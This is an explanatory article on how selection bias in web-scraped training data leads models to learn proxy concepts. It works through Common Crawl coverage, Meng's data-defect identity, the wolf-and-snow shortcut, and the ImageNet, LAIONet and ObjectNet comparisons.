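# Selection bias in web-scraped training data and the proxy concepts that models learn from it

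## What web data is a sample of

Web-scraped training data is text, images and other material that automated programs copy from public websites for training machine-learning models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the public web as the largest source of text for language models, the systems behind chatbots. Much of that text comes through Common Crawl, an archive that the Common Crawl Foundation has built since 2008 by regularly copying part of the web.

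Selection bias is the error that arises when a case's chance of entering a data set depends on what someone wants to learn from the data. Web data is prone to it because the web is not a random sample of anything. People photograph and write about what they find noteworthy, and much of what they produce never reaches a public page. A model trained on the rest can learn a proxy concept, which is a distinction that matches the one its designers intended in situations that appear on the web but differs from it elsewhere. Whether statistical methods can correct the bias depends on how the selection happened.

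### From a flooded street to a training example

Suppose a river floods a street in a small town. A neighbour photographs the water from an upstairs window, and the regional newspaper reports that Mill Lane was under two feet of water by noon. On most other days that year the street stayed dry, and nobody photographed it or reported that it was dry. There would probably be no picture of the flood either if it had come at three in the morning and gone down by six.

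The photograph now has to get onto a public page. A crawler can't collect it from a family group chat, and may not collect it from a social network. *Data Scout* (2026) describes a system for crawling the web for specialised training text, in this case mathematics, and gives the counts for each step. A search produced 181,449 starting addresses. Filters for paywalls, copyright restrictions, social media and irrelevant topics cut them to 119,478, spread over 21,937 subdomains. The team ran a trial crawl on 10,000 of those subdomains and scored only the 4,824 on which the crawler reached a cap of 500 pages. This excluded small sites, such as a parish website with eighty pages, whatever their content. The deep crawl covered 1,146 of the scored subdomains.

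The newspaper's sentence is already on a public page, but the crawler, the program that fetches pages, must still fetch that page. Each Common Crawl snapshot holds two to three billion addresses, which Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, treat as a partial sample of a changing population. The crawler ranks pages to fetch by harmonic centrality, a score that is high for sites reachable from the rest of the web in few links. As Paris and colleagues point out, no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched.

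Common Crawl covers regional newspapers rather poorly. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared how fully Common Crawl had covered each of 5.65 million hosts (roughly, websites) in early 2024 with the share of each host's pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was -0.08, so the crawler did not cover hosts more fully when more of their pages passed the filter. He estimates that the crawl failed to fetch 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had, disproportionately from national and regional news publishers and scholarly repositories. Sites ending in .uk made up 6.1% of the hosts and 23% of the shortfall. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages resemble its fetched ones, and "quality" here means only a classifier's score. Common Crawl set out to be a broad archive for many users, so the gap is not a malfunction.

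Visokay and colleagues found that 58% of Common Crawl's page captures between 2019 and August 2026 yielded at least 500 characters of main text. Training pipelines discard most of what the crawler fetched, largely based on scores from automatic quality classifiers. Ostendorff ran ten of these classifiers and found that their scores conflicted. DCLM scored the median non-English host higher than the median English one (0.29 against 0.0005), while a classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project scored it lower (0.37 against 0.49). If the flood had been in Wales and the newspaper in Welsh, the choice of filter could have raised or lowered the sentence's chance of being kept. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, add that toxicity filters may remove dialect disproportionately, and that deduplication, the removal of repeated text, may change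 how often a fact appears. If forty newspapers ran the same agency report of the flood, the training set might contain it only once.

### Probability samples and convenience samples

The target population is all the cases on which the designers want the model to be right, whether or not those cases appear on the web. For a system that spots flooded streets, it includes streets at night, streets in towns without a newspaper, and the many streets that are merely wet. The selection indicator S equals 1 for a case that is in the training data and 0 otherwise. The inclusion probability, P(S=1 | properties), is the chance that a case with given properties is included.

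For the flood, that chance is a product:

P(S=1) = P(recorded) × P(posted | recorded) × P(crawled | posted) × P(kept | crawled)

The chance of passing each stage depends on the properties of the case, and modest differences compound. If a daytime flood is twice as likely as a night-time flood to pass each of the four stages, it is sixteen times as likely to end up in the data.

A survey statistician would want to set each unit's chance of selection in advance. *Quantifying and mitigating selection bias in probability and nonprobability samples* (Bradley, 2023) defines a probability sample as one in which a random procedure picks the units and every unit in the population has a known chance of selection greater than zero. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) compares random selection to stirring soup before tasting it. If the soup is well stirred, one spoonful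 is enough, however large the pot.

A convenience sample is data gathered because it was easy to get, with inclusion probabilities that nobody set or knows. Statisticians usually class it as a type of nonprobability sample. *Correcting Selection Bias in Nonprobability Samples by Pseudo Weighting* (Liu, 2025) lists data scraped from social media among its examples of nonprobability samples. Some of the unknown probabilities are zero. A person without an account on a social network has no chance of appearing in data scraped from it, however many posts are collected.

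The distinction between probability samples and other samples is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Bradley argues that modern survey research contains no true probability samples, because the random draw is only one of several steps and the others depend on how people behave. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone surveys fell from 37% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. Still, a telephone pollster knows which numbers the computer dialled, while the web has no comparable list to sample from.

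Visokay and colleagues drew a random sample from the list of pages that Common Crawl captured. They sorted domains into six tiers by how well other sites link to them, drew domains at random within the tiers (taking all of the top one), and then drew pages at random within each domain. They therefore know each page's chance of entering the sample, which is the product of two known fractions. From 5.1 million pages, they estimate that about 24% of pages with usable text in August 2026 contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. Because this is a probability sample of a convenience sample, it supports firm statements about the archive, subject to the errors of AI-text detectors, for which they correct. It can't be used to estimate how many floods were never photographed. Their result also complicates the story of Mill Lane, since a page that a model wrote may not describe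 a real event.

### What training estimates

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that its predictions fit the examples it receives. Under the usual scoring rule, which penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the right answer, the best available strategy is to match the frequencies in those examples. With enough data and capacity the model therefore approaches

P(label | input, S=1),

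the probability of a label given an input *among selected cases*. The designers wanted P(label | input), without the S.

The label depends on the kind of training. In ordinary supervised learning, it is a category assigned to the input by a person or taken from a record, such as "flooded" for a photograph. In image-caption training, it is the text that accompanied the picture on its page. (Some systems learn to pick the true caption out of a batch instead of predicting its words, but they still learn from the pairing of picture and text.) In next-word prediction, which is how language models do most of their learning, the input is a stretch of text and the label is the word that came next. This label is easy to overlook because no one annotates the text, but someone chose that word, in a document that survived every stage of selection.

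Bayes' rule gives the gap between the two probabilities:

P(label | input, S=1) = P(label | input) × P(S=1 | input, label) / P(S=1 | input)

Suppose an image of a street in heavy rain is too blurred to show whether the street is flooded or just wet. Of every 1,000 streets that look like this, 10 are flooded. A flooded street has a 50% chance of ending up in the data, and a wet one has a 1% chance, so the data contain 5 flooded streets for every 9.9 wet ones. A model that fits these data perfectly will give the street a probability of about one in three of being flooded, when the correct probability for the target population is one in a hundred. If both kinds of street had the same chance of inclusion, selection would not have changed the probability for this image. Weighting methods try to correct for unequal chances of inclusion by counting rarely included cases more heavily.

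Researchers often draw such a process as a causal graph, in which arrows join named variables and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change the chances of B. In one such graph, "heavy rain" has arrows to "umbrellas" and "flood". "Flood" and "daylight" each have an arrow to S, because people photograph floods and can only photograph what they can see. Rain is a common cause of floods and umbrellas, so the two turn up together although neither causes the other. S is a common effect of flood and daylight. A common effect creates no link between its causes in the population as a whole, but looking only at cases with one value of it can create one, and every training example has S=1.

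### Why size alone does not help

One might hope that a few billion examples would wash all this out. Meng gives an exact account of why they need not. Let N be the size of the population, n the size of the sample, and σ the standard deviation across the population of whatever quantity is being averaged. Let ρ be the correlation, again across the whole population, between that quantity and S. Then

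sample average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The proof uses f for the fraction n/N, which is also the population average of S. The sample average of the quantity equals the population average of the product of S and the quantity, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the quantity leaves the covariance between S and the quantity, divided by f. The covariance is their correlation times their standard deviations, and S has standard deviation √(f(1 − f)) because it equals 1 for a fraction f of cases and 0 otherwise. Dividing that standard deviation by f gives √((1 − f)/f), the middle term. The proof doesn't assume randomness, so the result holds for every data set whose recorded values are accurate.

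Meng's main example is the American presidential election of 2016. He guesses, very roughly, that all the polls together reached 1% of the 231,557,000 eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. If we assume for simplicity that half the electorate supports Donald Trump, and that 0.95% of his supporters answer a poll compared with 1.05% of everyone else, that difference of a tenth of a percentage point gives a correlation of about -0.005. The middle term is √99, or 9.95, and σ is 0.5, so the error is -0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5, or -0.025, and the polls would show Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%.

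A simple random sample of about 400 would typically miss by as much as these 2.3 million answers, because its standard error is 0.5/√n, which equals 0.025 when n is 400. (Meng also works the case with the correlation at exactly 0.005 and gets 404.) The margin of error is therefore 5 percentage points, but a pollster who treated the 2.3 million answers as a random sample would report 0.06.

Polling ten times as many people with the same imbalance would not have corrected the estimate. If the poll had reached 9.5% of Trump's supporters and 10.5% of the rest, his share would still have come out at 47.5%, with a smaller reported margin of error. Covering more of the population does help, because the middle term falls to zero as n approaches N, but only slowly. With a correlation of 0.05, a data set that covers half the population is no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

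A correlation of 0.005 is about a hundred times larger than chance alone would typically produce in a simple random sample from that electorate, where its average size would be about 0.00005. Under random selection, ρ tends to shrink as the population grows. Self-selection has no mechanism that shrinks it, and if ρ stays fixed, the ratio of the error to the standard error of a random sample of the same size grows with √N.

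Two things limit how far this applies to training. First, the identity concerns an average, and Meng leaves individual predictions to a sequel. P(label | input) is itself an average of zeros and ones over cases that share an input, so the identity applies within each such group. But a neural network pools evidence across groups, and its error follows no formula this simple. Second, nobody can fill in the numbers for web data. Visokay and colleagues note that nobody can enumerate the web, and the set of all wet streets is even harder to enumerate.

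The correlation is the hardest number to get. Every case in a sample has S=1, so the sample contains no direct information about how S varies with anything. Meng could estimate ρ only because the election revealed the true answer. For each state, he compared the official results with the votes reported in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large online survey, by 35,829 people whom public records confirmed as voters. The correlations for Trump support clustered around -0.005, and nearly all were negative. In the same survey, the correlations for Hillary Clinton support centred on zero. Data quality in this sense depends on both the data set and the question, so a crawl that works well for learning English spelling may work badly for learning what a flooded street looks like at night.

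## The intended concept and the proxy the model learns

Data collected by searching for a word may suit one meaning of the word and not another. WordNet, a dictionary database, lists "puma" as another name for the cougar, a large American cat, but on the web the word usually refers to a sportswear brand. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2024) searched 400 million captioned web images for WordNet categories. When a caption contained "puma" but otherwise had little in common with the WordNet definition, the image was usually of the brand.

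A model trained on those captions would associate "puma" with shoes and logos. That association would suit a sports shop, but not a zoologist sorting camera-trap photographs. The captions don't indicate which of these users the model is for.

### Definitions and a worked example

The intended concept is the distinction the designer wants the model to draw across the target population. Formally, it is a function c that assigns the correct label to every case in that population. The label may depend on facts missing from the model's input. For example, a distant animal is a wolf or a husky even if its photograph shows only a grey dot.

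A trained model computes its answer from the input alone, using some rule f. The rule is a proxy concept if it agrees with the intended concept c on combinations of label and context that are common in the training data, but disagrees on combinations that are rare or missing. Context means features that accompany a case but are not part of the intended concept, such as the ground an animal stands on. A rule that errs equally often in every context is inaccurate, but it is not a proxy concept.

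Suppose the target population is 1,000 photographs of wolves and huskies, all taken from so far away that only the ground is recognisable. The photographers knew which animal they were looking at, so the captions are correct. Pictures of wolves in snow are popular, and husky owners mostly post photographs taken in the garden, so a photograph's chance of entering the training data depends on both the animal and the ground.

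| | Photos in the population | Inclusion probability | Expected photos in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |
| Wolf without snow | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Husky in snow | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Husky without snow | 250 | 0.8 | 200 |

The training data contain 250 wolves and 250 huskies, and 250 photographs with snow and 250 without. An audit of either animal or background alone would find the data balanced, because selection has changed only how often each animal appears with each background. The rule "wolf if there is snow" is right for 400 of the 500 training photographs, or 80%. In the population it is right for 500 of 1,000, or 50%, the same as chance.

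The example of the wolves and the snow comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a method for explaining a classifier's predictions. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to find out whether people would notice. They used a simple model and 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light patch at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten trusted the classifier, and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw which parts of each image had led to the prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

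The same paper also reports a case that was not set up deliberately. A classifier trained to tell messages in a Christian online discussion group from messages in an atheist one was right on 94.0% of held-out messages from the same collection, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects, half of them Christian and half atheist. It had relied on words such as those in message headers and the names of frequent posters. When the researchers removed many of these words and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on held-out messages and rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Some of the remaining gap may reflect how web pages differ from messages. A designer who compared the two classifiers on held-out messages would have chosen the one that did worse on the web pages, because those messages had come through the same selection as the training data.

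### When the photograph does not settle the answer

P(wolf | snow) is 250/500, or 0.5, in the population of distant photographs, but 200/250, or 0.8, in the training data. A model that fitted the training data perfectly would estimate 0.8, which is too high for the population.

Fitting the training data more closely makes the model worse on the target population. Under the usual scoring rule, the penalty for each photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right animal. A model that always answers 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.69 on the training data. One that answers 0.8 when there is snow and 0.2 when there is none has an average penalty of 0.50, so training favours it. On the target population, its average penalty is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for the model that always answers 0.5.

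McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, calls a task "unspecified" when the input contains no causes of the label, and uses a small simulation to show that such tasks are especially vulnerable to selection bias. The simulation starts with two unrelated random quantities, one that feeds into the input and one that feeds into the label, and keeps only the cases in which their sum, plus some noise, passes a threshold. About 5% of cases remain, and among these the two quantities are correlated. This selection produced a clear correlation between input and label when the input had no effect on the label, but left their correlation largely unchanged when the input did have an effect. McMilin then looked for the same pattern in how language models choose pronouns.

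*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core feature and a spurious one. During training, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. This definition exactly fits the distant photographs, which have no core feature. Snow raises the probability of a wolf from 0.5 to 0.8 in the training data but leaves it at 0.5 in the population.

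### When the photograph does settle the answer

If every photograph is sharp and the inclusion probabilities stay the same, each picture clearly shows whether the animal is a wolf, so P(wolf | photo) is 1 or 0. In Bayes' rule, P(S=1 | input, label) equals P(S=1 | input) when the input determines the label, so the two cancel. Selection still makes wolves without snow rare in the training data, but the correct answer for any photograph that could have been included is the same there as in the population. One might expect a good learner to ignore the snow.

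Models often rely on a proxy even when a more reliable feature is available. To find out why, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a simple case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each of their 1,000 training examples had one number that always matched the label, one that matched it about 90% of the time, and 298 that were random noise. They called the less reliable number the shortcut and made it ten times as large as the reliable one. A linear model, which adds up its inputs with a weight on each, got every training example right. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it got less than 40% right, even after 50,000 passes through the training data, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

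On the training examples, the model used the shortcut where it matched the label and got the exceptions right by effectively memorising their noise. This did not help with new exceptions, and the model got about 30% of those right.

Puli and colleagues trace this to the weights that training converges on. Many sets of weights separate the two classes without error. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the penalty, approaches the set with the smallest weights overall that still puts every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut moves the model's score as far as a weight of 1 on the reliable number, so relying on the shortcut keeps the weights small, and many tiny weights on the noise can correct the exceptions. They prove that the model relies more on the shortcut than on the reliable number if exceptions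 are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough columns of noise. Sharp photographs of wolves could plausibly meet these conditions, since snow may fill most of the frame while the animal fills a corner of it, and no two pictures have the same twigs in the same places.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that if an input consists only of the animal and the background, and all four combinations occur, the rule with the widest margin ignores the background. Real images contain many other details, and these matter. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they added a number representing background colour to each image and varied how strongly it correlated with the label in training. They then reversed the correlation for every test image. Test accuracy fell steadily as the training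 correlation rose from zero to perfect, even though the digits alone were enough to separate the classes.

These are linear models, and a large network might behave differently. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a network with two layers. The true rule is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true and which no linear model can represent. The training data also contain a linear cue. The paper proves that this cue competes with the true rule during training and eventually suppresses it, and that the cue inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

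If selection is complete, there are no exceptions for the learner to memorise. With inclusion probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the training data would contain 250 wolves in snow and 250 huskies without it. The rules "wolf if wolf-shaped" and "wolf if snow" would both classify every training example correctly, and no amount of further data from the same source would distinguish them. How the model then classifies a wolf on grass depends on the network's design, the training procedure and sometimes luck. McMilin recounts an experiment in which D'Amour and colleagues trained language models that differed only in their random starting values. The models varied substantially in how far they relied on links between gender and occupation.

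Researchers use "underspecified" for both of these situations, which causes some confusion. McMilin applies it to tasks whose input leaves the answer open, like the distant photographs. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial forecasting, follows D'Amour and colleagues in applying it to a training pipeline that can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. This happens because several quite different rules fit the data.

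### What separates the two cases

Most real photographs are somewhere between a grey dot and a portrait. The odds form of Bayes' rule covers the whole range. Among photographs with snow, selection multiplies the odds of a wolf by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and among those without snow it divides them by 4. For a distant animal, odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1. If the animal is blurred but its outline makes a wolf nine times as likely as a husky, the correct probability is 0.9 on any ground. A perfect fit to the selected data would give 36 to 1, or 0.97, with snow and 9 to 4, or 0.69, without. As the photograph gets clearer the odds grow without limit, and a factor of 4 stops mattering. (This assumes that blur does not affect a photograph's own chance of inclusion.)

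Changing the loss function, the formula that training minimises, can therefore reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts, but it would not fix the error on the distant photographs. Puli and colleagues designed loss functions that push every example towards the same distance from the boundary, instead of letting the easy examples end up farther from it. In their linear task, a model that reaches equal distances provably uses only the reliable feature, and the new losses also reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. For the distant photographs, a loss that produced a closer fit would only bring the model closer to 0.8. Getting back to 0.5 requires information about the selection, or about the population, that the 500 photographs do not contain.

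Testing a model on the rare combinations can reveal a proxy in either case. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) does this for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue, and the test swaps the cues. Besides the success rate, the researchers record how often the robot attempts the task paired with the cue, which distinguishes a robot that follows the wrong signal from one that is just clumsy. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) looks for the smallest test that decides between two candidate models that agree on all the existing data. For the two wolf rules, one photograph of a wolf on grass would be enough, but someone would first have to suspect that the model might be relying on snow.

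### Shortcuts, noise and bad measurements

Much of the research on this subject uses the term "shortcut learning", which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, stars appear in the top right or bottom left of an image and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the classes, and a small network learned position. They note that the network could not have inferred from the data that people meant it to classify by shape.

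A shortcut in this sense is a proxy concept, but the word suggests that the model could have used a better feature. That is true for the sharp photographs, but in the distant ones snow is the only usable clue. McMilin accordingly contrasts the "least effort" of shortcuts with features that a model uses as a last resort.

Models can also learn shortcuts from data without selection bias. Cows do spend their time on grass, as Geirhos and colleagues observe, so even a random sample of the world's cows would associate cows with grass. If the same association holds in the target population, a model is right to use grass as evidence when a photograph is blurred. It has learned a proxy if it misclassifies a clearly visible cow on a beach.

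Random label noise differs from the errors of a proxy rule because it doesn't follow a pattern. Suppose careless annotators mislabel 20% of the sharp photographs, regardless of animal or background. Wolves are still labeled "wolf" 80% of the time, with or without snow, so the more frequent label is the right one, and more data makes that clearer. When all the labels are correct, the snow rule also matches 80% of them in the training data, but all of its errors are wolves without snow and huskies with it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) illustrate the difference with height in *Measurement and Fairness*. Repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to the true height, but heights on dating websites average too high because both men and women overstate theirs, men more often and by more.

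Jacobs and Wallach mainly discuss a mistake that happens before training starts. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a patient's need for care, so researchers have to measure it through something they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care models that were meant to identify the patients with the greatest needs, but did so by predicting whose care would cost the most. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs because they had less access to care. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Even a complete record of every patient in the country would not have fixed this, because the designers had chosen the wrong quantity for the model to predict.

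A proxy is usually a stand-in that people choose deliberately, such as cost, but a proxy concept is a rule that a model learns in training, often without anyone knowing. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that Meta uses to check stand-in measurements, distinguishes two errors that can affect the same estimate: the stand-in may measure the wrong thing, and the cases may come from the wrong population. Web captions can have both problems. The word "puma" in a caption is a poor measure of whether the picture shows a cat, and the cat pictures that do carry the word are not a random sample of cats.

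### Words without an agreed meaning

Nobody can settle who counts as "professional" the way a zoologist can settle whether an animal is a puma. One could object that such a word means whatever people use it to mean. On this view, if web captions apply it mostly to people in suits, a model that has learned to detect suits has learned the concept, because there is no separate intended concept beyond that usage.

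Jacobs and Wallach discuss a similar difficulty with fairness, which they call essentially contested because people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. Some research traditions require a single understanding of such a concept before anyone measures it. Others require only that researchers state which understanding they are measuring, and Jacobs and Wallach prefer this approach because it is more practical. Under the second approach, a designer could define a professional as anyone who does skilled work for pay. That definition includes a nurse in scrubs and a plumber, so a model that relies on suits to identify professionals is using a proxy, and comparing its labels with employment records would show this.

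The designer could also agree with the objector and define a professional as anyone whom most English speakers would call one. But captions are only a convenience sample of English usage. Someone selling stock photographs has reasons to write "professional" that someone describing her sister does not. If a researcher showed random photographs to a random sample of English speakers and asked which ones show professionals, their answers might well differ from the captions. So even when usage alone defines the concept, a model trained on web captions can learn a different one.

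The objection holds if the designer wants the model to reproduce the captions, since the captions then define the right answer. It is also partly right when the designer has no particular meaning in mind, which may be common for general-purpose models because nobody can write down in advance what every word should mean. Until someone defines "professional", the question of whether looking for suits is a proxy has no answer. Jacobs and Wallach regard disputes over which meaning to adopt as disputes about values, and a larger crawl would not resolve them.

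## How the choice of items narrows a concept

Selection can change what a model learns about a single category, even without a misleading background. Suppose someone collects 1,000 candidate pictures of pillows, of which 700 show rectangular pillows and 300 show round pillows, bolsters and cat-shaped pillows. Annotators then judge whether each is a good picture of a pillow. If they keep 90% of the rectangular ones and 30% of the others, the finished data set has 630 rectangular pillows and 90 others, and the share of unusual shapes falls from 30% to 12.5%.

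Bayes' rule, which earlier gave the effect of selection on the label for an image, also gives its effect on the mix of images within a category y:

P(image | y, S=1) = P(image | y) × P(S=1 | image, y) / P(S=1 | y)

The annotators keep 72% of the pillows overall. The share of rectangular pillows is therefore multiplied by 0.9/0.72, or 1.25, and the share of the others by 0.3/0.72, or about 0.42. Every picture they keep shows a pillow, so checking the labels would find no mistakes. But a model that has rarely seen a cat-shaped pillow may learn that pillows are rectangular, a proxy concept that works on most pillows and fails on the rest.

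Shirali and Hardt found that models trained on ImageNet have trouble with pillows that aren't rectangular. ImageNet, a set of labeled photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main benchmark for computer vision for nearly a decade. Its creators searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each category and hired people to discard the bad results.

### Rebuilding ImageNet from captions

To find out how much it had mattered that people looked at the images when selecting them for ImageNet, Shirali and Hardt built a second version without that step. They started from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from web pages that Common Crawl copied between 2014 and 2021. An image could enter a category only if its caption contained one of the category's names from WordNet, and 21 million captions met this condition. The caption also had to be close in meaning to the category's name and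 definition. This second condition separated pumas the animals from the sportswear brand, which was the usual meaning of "puma" in LAION-400M.

The LAIONet dataset has 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To build it, researchers compared image captions with the text describing each category, using OpenAI's CLIP model. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are similar for an image and a caption that belong together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers required a similarity of at least 0.82 between the caption and the category text, because a higher threshold would have emptied many categories. They then dropped captions that fitted several categories, images tagged as unsafe, and images with the category's name written in them.

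Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's own test images, with all classes weighted equally. The drop didn't depend much on how the captions were matched. It was 10 to 15 points when CLIP was replaced with MPNet, a text encoder trained without images. With only the 50 best-matching captions in each class, it was 7 to 10 points for models that did well on ImageNet. Weighting the classes by their frequency in LAIONet lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, but the same weighting also lowered accuracy on ImageNet. The extra loss is therefore at least partly due to the models doing worse on common objects, and is weak evidence about the images within a class.

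When Shirali and Hardt had CLIP classify both sets by matching each image to the category texts, its accuracy differed by only 2 points. This suggests that the LAIONet images are not much harder and that few have the wrong label.

In almost two thirds of the classes, the images in LAIONet were significantly more varied than those in ImageNet. The researchers measured variety by comparing the CLIP embeddings of every pair of images in a class, with lower average similarity meaning more variety. The models tended to do worst where the difference in variety was largest. The models missed Egyptian cats that were statues or paintings, and boletes (a kind of mushroom) that were in a pan instead of a forest. They recognised a grille only on the front of a car. A few classes also differ in meaning. "Brass" in ImageNet is a memorial made of brass, while captions use the word for many other things.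 But such classes are too few to explain the overall drop.

### How much a caption reveals about a picture

Shirali and Hardt explain the difference with two causal graphs. In both of them, the category influences the image and the caption. In the graph for LAIONet, only the caption has an arrow to the selection indicator S, while in the graph for ImageNet the image has one too, because annotators saw the image before they decided. Without that second arrow, learning that an image was selected reveals nothing about it beyond what its caption already reveals:

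P(image | caption, S=1) = P(image | caption)

They call the caption an information bottleneck. A photograph of a pillow shows its shape, colour, lighting and surroundings, but the caption may be only "new pillow for the guest room". A selector that reads only the caption can't favour rectangular pillows unless the shape affects the wording. In the example with 1,000 candidates, perhaps 60% of the captions for rectangular pillows contain the word "pillow", compared with 50% for the others, since some people write "bolster" instead. A search for the word would find 420 rectangular pillows and 150 others. Unusual shapes would make up 26% of the results, which is much closer to their 30% share of the candidates than the 12.5% in the annotators' selection.

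Selecting images by caption can narrow a category even when the captions are short. A search for "rectangular pillow" uses only the caption, yet it would return almost only rectangular pillows. The argument that caption-based selection avoids this narrowing therefore also has to assume that, among pictures of one category, selection does not depend on how the picture looks. Shirali and Hardt think this assumption is reasonable for LAIONet because they deliberately did not search for visual descriptions.

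### Did ImageNet's annotators cause the difference?

A different source of photographs could also have made ImageNet less varied, so Shirali and Hardt ran three further tests. The most direct one uses ImageNetV2, a recreation of ImageNet's test set that Recht and colleagues published in 2019. Each image has a selection frequency, the fraction of crowd workers who picked it as belonging to the category. The data set comes in three versions, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93. The version with the lowest average was about as varied as LAIONet. As the average rose, the classes became more uniform and more like those of ImageNet.

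This result could mean that annotators preferred typical pictures or that the lenient version contained more mistakes, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations. A picture that a quarter of the workers rejected may not show the category at all, and wrong pictures also make a class look varied.

Another test used the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags, which other researchers had restored for about a third of ImageNet. Most of this text matched its image's category well. But where the match was poor, on average at least 5% of the other categories fitted the text better than the right one. A search of the text alone would have been unlikely to place those images in their categories, so something besides the text must have influenced their selection.

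Finally, they found the LAION caption most similar to each restored ImageNet text and collected those captions' images. If text had determined the selection in both cases, the two sets of images should have looked alike. But in almost 70% of the classes, the new images were significantly more varied. Many ImageNet texts had no close match in LAION, though, and when the researchers required closer matches, the gap shrank but did not disappear. The restored text may also lack some of the information the search engine used at the time. The last two tests show that the images themselves influenced the selection, but Shirali and Hardt acknowledge that a search engine that analysed images could have had the same effect as the annotators.

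### LAION had a filter of its own

The selection of LAIONet also depended on the images, which is a serious objection to treating it as a selection by caption alone. Shirali and Hardt searched LAION-400M, which already excluded every image whose CLIP similarity to its caption was below 0.3. The graph for LAIONet should therefore also have an arrow from the image to S.

The main comparison between ImageNet and LAION probably holds even though LAION was filtered with CLIP. If CLIP gives its highest scores to typical pictures, the filter removed unusual pillows from LAION, so the unfiltered web would be even more varied than LAION, which was already more varied than ImageNet. If CLIP favours unusual pictures, the comparison exaggerates the difference, but nothing in the paper suggests that CLIP does this.

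Two of the supporting claims are weaker. CLIP's similar accuracy on the two data sets is less reassuring because CLIP had already filtered out the images it could not match to their captions. Shirali and Hardt also warn that CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet because it learned its text and image embeddings together. They suggest that the frequency of each class in LAIONet reflects its natural distribution on the web and probably worldwide. Whether it reflects the web depends on what CLIP discarded. For it to reflect the world, people everywhere would have to photograph, post and caption all kinds of objects at the same rate, and do so in English, since the WordNet names are English words.

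### Photographs taken to order

An older experiment, *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), avoided web images because people choose which photographs to share on sites such as Flickr, which favours certain backgrounds, angles and lighting. The researchers paid crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app assigned each worker an object to find, one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 rotations and one of three viewpoints, all chosen at random. The workers saw no example pictures, so that they would not look for, say, a typical teapot. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 photographs taken by 5,982 workers, covering 313 kinds of object.

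ImageNet has classes for 113 of these. On those classes, six well-known models trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, for example, classified 29% of the new photographs correctly. Seven people in a preliminary check were right about 95% of the time.

Two later papers dispute what caused the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the models had learned from pictures of single objects, while ObjectNet shows scenes with several objects, and that the test should have used only the part of each image around the target. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that this difference alone could account for the drop. Barbu and colleagues described their objects as mostly centred and rarely hidden, and many of their backgrounds as not particularly cluttered, so clutter is unlikely to be the whole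 explanation. But clutter did differ between the two data sets, and nobody had randomised it.

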